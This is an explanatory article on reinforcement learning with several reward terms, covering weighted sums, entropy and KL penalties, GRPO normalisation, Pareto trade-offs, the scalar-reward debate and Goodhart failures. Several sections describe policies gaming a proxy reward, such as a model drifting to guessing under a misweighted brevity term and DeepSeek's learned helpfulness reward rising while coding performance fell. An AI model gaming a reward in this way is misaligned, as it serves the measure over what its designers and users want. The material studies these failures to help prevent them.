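# Competing Reward Terms in Reinforcement Learning: Misweighted Objectives, Entropy Bonuses and Goodhart's Law

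## Rewards made of several terms

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers rarely want only one thing from a system, and the simplest way to ask for several is to add several scores together. A designer who wants a language model to give correct and short answers might write

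reward = correctness + w × brevity

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Brevity runs from 0 for a very long answer to 1 for a very short one. The weight w sets how much a point of brevity counts relative to a point of correctness. Correctness is the task reward, the term that scores the job itself. Brevity is an auxiliary reward, a term that the designer adds to guide learning or shape behaviour.

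Rewards of this kind are common in practice. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on the equally weighted sum of an accuracy score and a format score, which checked that the model put its reasoning between designated tags. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, so for its successor, R1, the company added a third term equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. In *MAGE* (2026), a language-model agent gains 10 points for success, loses 10 for failure and loses 0.5 for an invalid action. It also receives a length penalty that rises from 0 to 1 over the second half of the permitted length, which is too small for the agent to gain much by failing quickly.

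### What the training maximises

A policy is a rule that gives every available action a probability in every situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete run of the policy, such as a full answer to a prompt.

The return of a rollout is the total reward it collects. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

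G = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the action at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since a policy chooses at random among its actions, the training algorithm maximises the expected return, which is the average of G over all the rollouts the policy might produce. If an answer receives a single score at the end, and nothing is discounted, the return is just that score.

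Sums of rewards are easy to analyse because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If the reward is correctness + w × brevity, a policy's expected return is its average correctness plus w times its average brevity. Knowing these two averages for each policy is enough to work out which policy a given weight favours.

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not any reward term measures it. The proxy reward is what the algorithm maximises, in this case the weighted sum, and it may differ from the true objective. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the reward signal in that kind of training, where a learned model of human preferences supplies the score, as "at best a proxy objective".

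Goodhart's law concerns the gap between a proxy and the true objective. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 article on monetary policy, and its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski and colleagues give the example of exams. Results normally track a student's knowledge, but a student under enough pressure to score well may cheat, which raises the score without improving the student's knowledge. In reinforcement learning, the law implies that the true objective will at first improve as the algorithm pushes the proxy up. After some point, which Karwowski and colleagues explain through the geometry of the set of possible policies, further optimisation still raises the proxy but lowers the true objective. This later phase is called a Goodhart failure.

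### Three answering styles

Suppose, for example, a model can answer questions in three styles. It can work through the problem at length (careful), give a few lines of working (brief), or state an answer with no working (guess). The designer's true objective is correctness + 0.5 × brevity. The numbers below are invented.

| Style | Average correctness | Average brevity | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
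| Careful | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Brief | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Guess | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The brief style is best, even though the careful style is correct more often. This designer would knowingly give up 20 percentage points of correctness for shorter answers, so a fall in the task reward does not prove that training has gone wrong. DeepSeek accepted a similar but milder trade-off. When the company tested its language term on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the term kept the language of the reasoning consistent, while consistency declined during training without it. With the term, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. *DeepSeek-R1* justifies the term by saying that people prefer readable output, which amounts to treating readability as part of the true objective.

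An auxiliary reward does not always reduce performance. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) describes a run that subtracted 0.5 × (length ÷ maximum length) from the reward on a yes-or-no task about stories, and gave no reward to answers that hit the length limit. Accuracy and efficiency both improved. The researchers suspected that the same penalty would be harder to balance in long-form writing, where length is part of the task. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025), a format term made no significant difference to performance, and the researchers dropped it.

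### From a reward to a change in the policy

Most of the algorithms in this field are policy-gradient methods. They sample rollouts from the current policy, score them, and adjust the policy's parameters to favor the better ones. *ExTra* (2026) defines the advantage as how much better a sampled response is than the policy's expected response to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes a response more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage near zero leaves the policy almost unchanged.

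Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, estimates the baseline with a second neural network, often about as large as the model in training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

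Suppose a group of four answers is scored by the reward correctness + 0.5 × brevity, where each term is 0 or 1. A correct short answer earns 1.5, a correct long one 1, a wrong short one 0.5 and a wrong long one 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.56, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update makes both correct answers more likely, with about three times as much weight on the short one. If all four answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

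By this stage, each answer has a single total reward, which doesn't show which terms the points came from. With w = 1, a correct long answer and a wrong short answer each earn exactly 1 point, so the update treats them alike.

### Entropy and the KL penalty

A brevity term scores an answer, while two other common auxiliary terms score the policy. These two are easy to miss because they are often outside the list of rewards, elsewhere in the training code.

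Entropy measures how random the policy's choices are. For a policy π in situation s,

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a, the sum runs over all available actions, and the natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. If the three answering styles are the actions, a model that always picks the same style has an entropy of 0. One that picks a single style 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time has 0.64 nats, and one that picks all three equally often has ln 3, or about 1.10. An entropy bonus adds α × H(π) to the reward, with the entropy coefficient α as its weight. The purpose is exploration: a model that never tries the brief style can't discover that it pays. But correctness appears nowhere in the formula, and the even mixture collects its 1.10 nats however bad the guesses are.

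The KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler) is a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. For a prompt x and possible answers y,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) ln [π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)]

The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model favours answers to which the reference model gave low probability. If the reference model used the three styles equally often and training produced a model that was always brief, the divergence would be ln 3, and a weight β of 0.1 would make the penalty 0.11 points. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for this penalty: a learned reward model contains errors, and a policy that maximises its score without restraint may exploit them.

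The weight of the KL penalty, β, varies considerably between projects. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Some recent projects omit the penalty, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it directly to the loss, so GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation rescales the rewards but not the penalty.

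### Three different faults

When training on a sum of rewards ends badly, people tend to blame the weights. The weights are only one suspect.

The sum may be the wrong objective. Suppose the designer in the example sets w to 2 instead of 0.5. The careful style now scores 1.0, the brief style 1.8 and the guess 2.1. An algorithm that maximizes this reward perfectly will produce a model that guesses, which scores 0.60 on the true objective when 0.90 was available. A stronger algorithm will only reach that result sooner. A missing term can do the same damage as a wrong weight. The reward in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) adds points for length (up to 50 words), varied wording and containing a punctuation mark, and deducts points for answers of under five words. An answer of fifty different words ending in a full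 stop gets full marks on every term, even if it is false. The paper acknowledges this and relies on the model's earlier supervised training for factual accuracy.

A term can also measure the wrong thing. When DeepSeek used a learned model to score helpfulness, the reward kept rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. In the final training stage of R1, the company used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

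The algorithm can also distort a correctly weighted sum. Even if the designer chose w = 0.5 correctly, the update uses advantages, where a term's influence (its effective weight) can differ from the weight the designer set. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that GRPO's normalisation can give identical advantages to different combinations of rewards. In an experiment very close to the example here, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped, even though the two rewards had equal weights.

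Finally, training can be unstable even when the sum of the reward terms is right. In the same experiment, the GRPO run began to deteriorate after roughly 400 of its 500 steps. Correctness declined, and the longest answers in each batch grew sharply even though the average length score stayed close to perfect. Goodhart's law does not explain this deterioration, because the proxy itself was falling.

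That difference helps with diagnosis if someone measures the true objective separately from the reward. A proxy that rises while the true objective falls suggests that the sum is misstated. If the proxy settles well below a level that a known policy could reach, the algorithm is more likely at fault, and if it collapses or fluctuates widely, training is unstable. These signs can overlap because one fault may cause another. Liu and colleagues suggest that inaccurate advantages contributed to the late decline in their GRPO run. When they normalised each reward separately, correctness kept improving to the end.

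## When two reward terms really conflict

When one reward term rises and another falls, there may be a trade-off between them, meaning that no policy maximises both. The designer then has to decide how to weight them. Alternatively, there may be only a gradient conflict, in which a policy good at both exists but the updates that improve one term currently damage the other. In that case, the designer needs a better way of training.

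### Trade-offs

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto front.

All three answering styles in the earlier example are Pareto-optimal. The careful style averages 0.8 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the brief style 0.6 and 0.6, and the guess 0.1 and 1.0. Switching from careful to brief raises brevity by 0.5 and lowers correctness by 0.2. Switching from brief to the guess raises brevity by another 0.4 but lowers correctness by 0.5. No policy reaches both 0.8 for correctness and 1.0 for brevity, so better training can't remove the conflict.

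Many pairs of reward terms involve no such trade-off. DeepSeek's accuracy and format rewards are compatible in principle, since a response can give the correct answer and put its reasoning between the right tags.

### Gradient conflicts

The gradient of a reward term is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that term fastest. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

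Two reward terms can have conflicting gradients even when they share the same optimum. Suppose a model has parameters x and y, and its reward terms are −x² and −(x + y)². Both terms reach their maximum of 0 at x = 0, y = 0, so there is no trade-off at the optimum. But at x = 1, y = −2, their gradients are (−2, 0) and (2, 2). The first term improves fastest if x falls, while the second improves fastest if x and y both rise equally. The gradients sum to (0, 2), so a small step in that direction improves the second term and leaves the first unchanged.

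Gradient surgery removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. If g₁ and g₂ conflict, the method replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ ÷ ‖g₂‖²) g₂

and treats g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁. It leaves gradients that don't conflict alone. In the example, the altered gradients are (−1, 1) and (0, 2), which add up to (−1, 3). A step of one tenth of that length takes the first term from −1 to −0.81 and the second from −1 to −0.64. A plain step of one tenth also takes the second term to −0.64, but the first stays at −1.

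Yu and colleagues acknowledge that conflict isn't harmful in itself, because adding the gradients is the correct way to improve a sum. They expect conflict to cause problems when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the landscape curves sharply. A step then helps the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and harms the other task more. In their example, two deep, curved valleys meet at a joint optimum, and a standard optimiser stalls before reaching it. In their experiments on reinforcement learning with several tasks, gradient surgery improved results by more than 30 percentage points over earlier approaches. The method needs a separate gradient for each term, and an algorithm that adds up the rewards first does not compute these.

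Gradient surgery doesn't help when improving one term always worsens the other. If the two terms are −x² and −(x − 1)², with a weight w on the second, their weighted sum is highest at x = w ÷ (1 + w), so the weight determines the compromise. But everywhere between 0 and 1, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so surgery cancels both and training stops at the current value of x, whatever the weight.

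For two convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove that gradient surgery ends either at the optimum of the sum or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice because gradients estimated from small batches are noisy. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) describes the two-task guarantee as convergence to a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change improves both tasks. It also criticizes surgery for lacking a clear objective at each step. Surgery therefore can't be relied on to find the particular compromise a designer wants.

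### Telling them apart in practice

A negative cosine between the two gradients doesn't show which problem a training run has. Unless the gradients are exactly opposed, some small change would improve both terms, but further changes may still require a trade-off. Comparing trained models is more informative. If any model beats another on both terms, the weaker one was not on the Pareto front, and a trade-off between the terms doesn't explain why it scored lower.

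Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, trained models on mathematics for accuracy alone, and then for accuracy together with a length limit. Over five benchmarks, their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 39.9% accuracy when trained for accuracy alone, with 77.8% of its answers within the limit. Their own two-reward method, which adjusts each reward's weight to the spread of its scores, reached 42.2% and 99.9%, so the accuracy-only model was not on the Pareto front. But a plain weighted sum of the same two rewards gave 39.0% accuracy and 96.4% within the limit. Someone who had tried only the weighted sum would probably have concluded that shortening answers reduces accuracy.

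The results were different with 8 billion parameters. Training on accuracy alone gave 52.6% accuracy, with 63.5% of answers within the limit. All four two-reward methods lowered accuracy, and the most accurate two-reward run gave 47.5%, with 99.9% of answers within the limit. This is consistent with a trade-off but doesn't prove one, because a better method might still find a model that does better on both.

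In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained Sarashina, a Japanese model, to translate, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. Ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.70 to 0.86 but lowered accuracy from 0.66 to 0.62. Normalising each reward separately raised readability to 0.76 and accuracy to 0.69, so it was possible to improve both from the starting point. Ordinary GRPO still produced more readable translations, however, so a trade-off may remain at higher levels of readability.

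### The geometry of a weighted sum

Where there is a trade-off, a weight determines a point on the Pareto front. A diagram shows which point, with each style plotted by its average correctness on the horizontal axis and its average brevity on the vertical axis. A stochastic policy can mix the styles. One that is careful half the time and brief half the time averages 0.7 for correctness and 0.35 for brevity, the midpoint of the line between those two styles. The mixtures of all three styles fill a triangle with the styles at its corners.

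With more policies the shape has more corners, but it remains convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This is because a model can always choose between two policies with a weighted coin toss before it starts.

All points with the same total reward, correctness + w × brevity, lie on a straight line with slope −1/w. Maximising the reward means moving this line outwards until it is about to leave the triangle. The last point it touches is normally a corner, but if the line is parallel to the last edge it reaches, every point on that edge ties for best.

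The thresholds follow from setting the totals equal. The total is 0.8 + 0.1w for careful and 0.6 + 0.6w for brief, so they tie when 0.2 = 0.5w, at w = 0.4. The total for guess is 0.1 + w, so it ties with brief when 0.5 = 0.4w, at w = 1.25.

| Weight w | Careful | Brief | Guess | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.40 | Careful |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Brief |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.32 | 1.30 | Brief |
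| 1.3 | 0.93 | 1.38 | 1.40 | Guess |

Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1.2 doesn't change the best policy, but raising it from 1.2 to 1.3 cuts correctness from 60% to 10%. A designer who increases a weight gradually and sees no harm can't infer that the next small increase will be harmless.

The thresholds also show how much correctness is lost for each point of brevity gained, which is 0.4 points between careful and brief and 1.25 between brief and guess. The weight is the most correctness the designer is willing to give up for a point of brevity. Because the weight sets this rate of exchange, weighted sums suit objectives that already have prices. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) gives the example of resources that people can buy and sell on an open market.

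A real language model has far more than three policies available. If the front has many corners close together, the thresholds are also close together, and the best policy changes in small steps. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty also smooths the jumps, because neither assigns a fixed score to each answer. Training may also stop well short of the best policy. Sudden jumps are therefore worth watching for, but not every run will have them.

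### What no weight can single out

A designer might want the shortest answers that keep correctness at 70% or higher. The best policy is then an even mixture of the careful and brief styles, with averages of 0.7 and 0.35. No weight makes that mixture uniquely optimal. The careful style scores higher at weights below 0.4, and the brief style scores higher at weights above 0.4. At exactly 0.4, every mixture of the two ties, including the pure brief style, which misses the correctness target by 10 percentage points. A constraint on correctness can reach such mixtures directly.

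Linear weights can also miss a Pareto-optimal policy when policies are deterministic, meaning they always pick the same style in the same situation. Suppose we replace the brief style with a sketchy one that scores 0.4 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity. Among the three deterministic policies, the sketchy style is Pareto-optimal because it is briefer than careful and more often correct than the guess. Yet no weight selects it. Careful and guess tie at w = 7/9, or about 0.78, where each scores about 0.88 and the sketchy style only 0.79. At any other weight, one of those two is even further ahead. In the diagram, the sketchy style sits in a dent in the front. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) cite such solutions as a known limitation of linear weights.

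How much this matters depends on whether the designer accepts a policy that chooses at random. Choosing equally often between the careful and guess styles averages 0.45 and 0.55 on the two rewards, which dominates the sketchy style. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) states more generally that, once stochastic policies are allowed, the policies that are optimal under some weighting are enough to build an optimal policy for any preference that increases with each objective. But this result concerns averages. Someone who asks the model only one question gets either a careful answer or a guess, and might well prefer a style that reliably gives a sketchy answer.

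### Is one reward enough?

These limits bear on a wider dispute over whether a single number can express everything a designer might want. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward (a single number rather than a list, or vector, of separate rewards).

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that the hypothesis allows a problem to have several objectives but implies that a designer can always convert them into one. They describe three situations in which the conversion is impossible, impractical or unhelpful. The weights may be unknown during training, as when a transport system must pay for pollution at a price that changes daily. People may be unable to state their weights, for example how much faster a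 train line would have to make journeys to justify spoiling a beautiful view. Or the right way to combine the objectives may not be a weighted sum, in which case standard algorithms may not be able to add up the combined reward step by step.

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton took the hypothesis further in "Reward is enough" (2021), arguing that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. They write, in passages that Vamplew and colleagues quote, that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They treat multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions do not usually generalise.

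Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar reward is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They grant that it could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but mainly object that a weighted sum can't represent every preference. It can't represent a lexicographic preference, for instance, which puts any gain in one objective, however small, ahead of any gain in another. They add that an agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt quickly when priorities change. This is a good practical reason to keep the terms separate, but it applies even when a weighted sum describes the current goal perfectly, so it doesn't show that there are goals scalar rewards can't express.

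In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a theorem about which tasks a scalar Markovian reward can express. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current situation and action. They define a task as a ranking of all policies, and a reward expresses the task if it produces the same ranking. If the ranking depends only on each policy's expected return on several rewards, a scalar Markovian reward can express it only if it matches the ranking given by a weighted sum of those rewards. The result resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining individuals' preferences into a group's. Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out four familiar tasks, except in degenerate cases.

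| Task | How it ranks policies | When a scalar Markovian reward cannot express it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first reward, with later rewards only breaking ties | Whenever at least two rewards are non-trivial and rank policies in neither the same nor exactly the opposite order |
| Best worst case | By the lowest of the policy's expected returns | Unless the same reward gives the lowest return for every policy |
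| Most targets met | By the number of rewards that reach their thresholds | Whenever some policies meet at least one threshold that others miss |
| Constrained | By the second reward once the first reaches its threshold, and by the first until then | Unless the two rewards rank policies identically, no policy exceeds the threshold, or every policy meets it |

The answering styles show why a weighted sum can't express the best-worst-case task. Careful and guess both have a lowest score of 0.1, so they tie. A weighted sum that makes them tie must also give every mixture of the two the same total. But the even mixture has a lowest score of 0.45, so it should rank above both.

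Much of the case against scalar reward depends on defining a task as a complete ranking of policies. In this example, the brief style is the best policy under the worst-case rule and also under a weighted sum with any weight between 0.4 and 1.25. Skalse and Abate accept that some Markovian reward can always express a task defined as a single desired policy, if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current situation. They prefer the stricter definition because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. That is a sound reason for caution, although a designer may not need to rank policies correctly if training will never produce them. The 70% correctness target is a harder case for defenders of scalar reward, because a weighted sum fails to single out even the best policy.

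A second theorem concerns the claim about risk. Given a choice between a certain 5 points and an even chance of 11 or nothing, an ordinary learner takes the gamble, which is worth 5.5 on average. The usual way to model caution is to apply a curve to the total, so that each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward can reproduce such a curve over every conceivable sequence of events if the discount factor is at least 0.5. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each situation can be reached in only one way. Text generation has this shape because the situation includes all the text so far, so a designer who scores finished answers can apply any curve to each score. Scoring single answers still can't capture the four tasks in the table, because they depend on a policy's averages over many answers.

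Other work supports the view that a scalar reward is enough only under certain conditions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks have no Markovian reward, and provides efficient algorithms that check whether a task has one and, if so, construct it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives axioms that a set of preferences must satisfy for a scalar reward to suffice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these axioms rule out incomparable outcomes and incommensurable values. One weighted sum is enough for a designer who would trade correctness for brevity at a fixed rate, but generally not for one who has a minimum standard or a strict priority.

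Reinforcement learning can still be used for tasks that don't fit into one fixed reward. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for lexicographic and constrained tasks, and suggest a general method for any objective that is a smooth function U of the expected returns J₁, J₂ and so on. A policy-gradient algorithm can follow the gradient of U, which by the chain rule is the sum of the gradients of the separate returns, each multiplied by ∂U/∂Jᵢ. Every update still uses a weighted sum, but the weights change as the policy improves.

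## How a misweighted sum becomes a Goodhart failure

Suppose the designer of the question-answering model wants correctness + 0.5 × brevity but sets the weight on brevity to 1.5. The proxy reward is then 0.95 for the careful style, 1.50 for the brief style and 1.60 for the guess, while the true objective is 0.85, 0.90 and 0.60. Moving from careful to brief raises both, so the wrong weight appears to work at first. Moving from brief to guess raises the proxy again but lowers the true objective.

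How far a model travels along this route depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training favours a higher proxy over whatever holds the policy in place. Suppose the untrained model is careful 90% of the time, brief 9.9% of the time and guesses 0.1% of the time, and a KL penalty with weight β holds it near that mixture. The best policy then gives each style a probability proportional to

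starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

so a smaller β means more pressure.

| KL weight β | Careful | Brief | Guess | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 94% | 3% | 1.48 | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 1.56 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1.60 | 0.60 |

At β = 0.1, training on the misweighted reward improves the model. Brief answers started out 99 times as common as guesses, and guessing's 0.1-point advantage on the proxy is too small to close that gap. At β = 0.02, the same advantage multiplies the odds of guessing rather than answering briefly by 148, and the true objective falls below its starting value. A strong enough KL penalty can therefore hide a wrong weight, but it may not protect the model if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed (extremely large errors are fairly common).

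*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses a reward of this kind, α × acceptability + (1 − α) × a spurious feature. The spurious feature earns reward in the preference data without making an answer more acceptable. Under a similar exponential formula, the distortion depends on how the spurious feature is distributed at each level of acceptability. In a small example from the paper, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. In the answering-styles example, the spurious part is the extra point of weight on brevity, and the least valuable style gains the most reward from it.

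### Why the path turns

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall of the true objective with a geometric argument. It starts from the occupancy measure of a policy,

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

which is how often the policy takes action a in situation s, with later visits counting for less. A policy's expected return is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all situations and actions, so every reward function is linear in the occupancy measure. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides, and each of its corners is a deterministic policy. The answering example has one situation and three actions, so the occupancy measure is just the three probabilities and the polytope is again a triangle.

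Some differences between rewards don't affect behaviour. For instance, adding a point to the score of all three styles doesn't change any ranking. Karwowski and colleagues remove such differences by projecting each reward onto the space in which the polytope lies. With a single situation, this means subtracting the average score of the actions from each action's score. They then measure the angle between the projected proxy and the projected true reward. An angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

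The mechanism is clearest when the weight is too low. With w = 0.3, the styles score 0.83, 0.78 and 0.40 on the proxy. Subtracting each set's average gives 0.16, 0.11 and −0.27 for the proxy scores and roughly 0.07, 0.12 and −0.18 for the true scores. The angle between these two centered lists is about 15 degrees, so the proxy looks good.

Suppose optimization starts from an even mixture of the three styles and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the triangle, that direction is the projected proxy. It lies within 90 degrees of the projected true reward, so the true objective also rises. Guesses become rarer and disappear when the mixture reaches 53% careful and 47% brief. By then the proxy has risen from 0.67 to 0.81 and the true objective from 0.78 to 0.87.

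Once the probability of guessing reaches zero, it can't fall further, so the path turns and follows the edge of the triangle towards the end with the higher proxy. Careful scores 0.05 higher than brief on the proxy but 0.05 lower on the true objective, so the proxy rises to 0.83 while the true objective falls to 0.85.

With w = 1.5, the angle is about 119 degrees, and the true objective falls from the first step when training starts from the same even mixture. In the earlier table, the true objective rises at first because that model began with hardly any guesses. The exponential formula multiplies probabilities, so a rare style stays rare for some time. Real policy-gradient training is similar because it can only reinforce answers that the model samples.

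Larger problems have many more boundaries, and the path may turn at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that under steepest ascent, the proxy reward gained per unit of distance shrinks along the path. Later segments therefore point increasingly far from the proxy's direction and are more likely to lower the true reward. A smaller angle between the proxy and true rewards makes a drop in true reward less likely.

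However, it doesn't limit how bad the fall can be. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with a final goal worth a large reward M, which it can reach only rarely, and an intermediate goal that helps it get there. The proxy mistakenly gives a reward of M/20 for each step at the intermediate goal, so an agent that stays there averages M/20 per step. An agent that goes for the final goal must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. If it could be at the final goal for only one step in a hundred, it would average about M/100. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the intermediate goal and never receives the final goal's reward. In geometric terms, the set of achievable occupancy measures is almost flat because no policy can visit the final goal often, and a slight change in the reward's direction moves the best policy from one end of the set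 to the other.

### How often the true reward fell

To estimate how common these failures are, Karwowski and colleagues used four families of small simulated environments: grids, grids with a cliff edge, tree-shaped environments, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. In each one they drew two random reward functions. One served as the true reward R₀, and they made ten proxies by mixing in the other, R₁:

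proxy = (1 − t) × R₀ + t × R₁

with t between 0 and 1. These proxies are misweighted sums in a pure form, since R₁ deserves no weight at all. The researchers varied the discount factor, the share of rewards set to zero and the optimisation pressure, which they controlled either with an entropy bonus or by making each action's probability depend exponentially on its value. Over a total of 30,400 data points, the true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. The falls were less severe for agents that discounted the future heavily.

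This is good evidence that Goodhart failures can occur without an unusual environment or a reward designed to mislead. It doesn't show how often they occur in language-model training, because the count includes falls of any size and designers don't choose their auxiliary rewards at random.

The geometry also gives a stopping rule. A designer who believes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ should stop as soon as the proxy gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the projected proxy. Below that rate, the next step would lower at least one possible true reward within θ of the proxy. In the example with w = 0.3 and θ = 15 degrees, the threshold is about 0.086. The proxy rises by 0.33 per unit of distance on the first stretch but by only 0.035 along the edge, so the rule stops the run where it meets the edge, with the true objective at its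 peak of 0.87.

The rule is cautious because it protects every candidate for the true reward, including the wrong ones. If the designer's true weight were 0.35, the careful style would be best, but a 15-degree bound would still stop the run at the edge, for a score of 0.82 when 0.835 was available. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, early stopping prevented every fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when θ was small. The rule offers no protection if the true angle is larger than θ. It also needs the occupancy measure, which takes a lot of computation to estimate in large environments, and the estimates are noisy. This is a serious obstacle for language models, where every possible text is a separate situation. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a Goodhart failure is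 essential.

### When a term is missing

A weight can also be wrong because it is zero. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove from four premises that leaving out something the designer values can make optimisation arbitrarily harmful.

1. The designer values several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
2. Resources are limited and every attribute uses some, so at the limit, raising one attribute means lowering another.
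3. The proxy increases with each attribute that it includes, but it leaves out at least one.
4. The system keeps optimising the same proxy for as long as it can be improved.

If the process converges, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute, use the freed resources to increase an included one, and raise the proxy further.

This result alone doesn't imply disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. Showing that the loss is unlimited takes two more premises. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Second, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable (formally, the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a compact set). Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to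 satisfy the second premise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources put into it, and require that sensitivity fall towards zero as the attribute grows. The system then keeps sacrificing attributes the designer badly needs to increase others the designer hardly needs more of.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four values, and the squares of those values can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, because they are easier to measure, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. When the system starts with high diversity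 and well-being, total utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below its starting value. The same happens in this model with any other pair of attributes in the proxy.

In this example, misweighting a term does much less damage than leaving it out. If the proxy included all four attributes but gave revenue double its proper weight, the system would settle at about 7.6 for revenue and 3.8 for each of the others, for a total of 18.9. The loss is small because the limit on resources is a smooth curve, so changing a weight moves the best state gradually, without the sudden jumps seen between answering styles.

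Real training runs violate several of the premises. Correctness can't fall below zero, so a true objective made of bounded scores can't become arbitrarily bad, although one that includes outside harms might. Runs usually end after a limited number of steps, often with a KL penalty, so they don't fully optimise the proxy. Many models also start well inside the resource limit, where nothing has to be sacrificed yet. The 4-billion-parameter mathematics model in the previous section became more accurate and gave shorter responses when a length reward was added in the right way. These differences reduce or delay the damage, but they don't remove the incentive to neglect what the reward leaves out.

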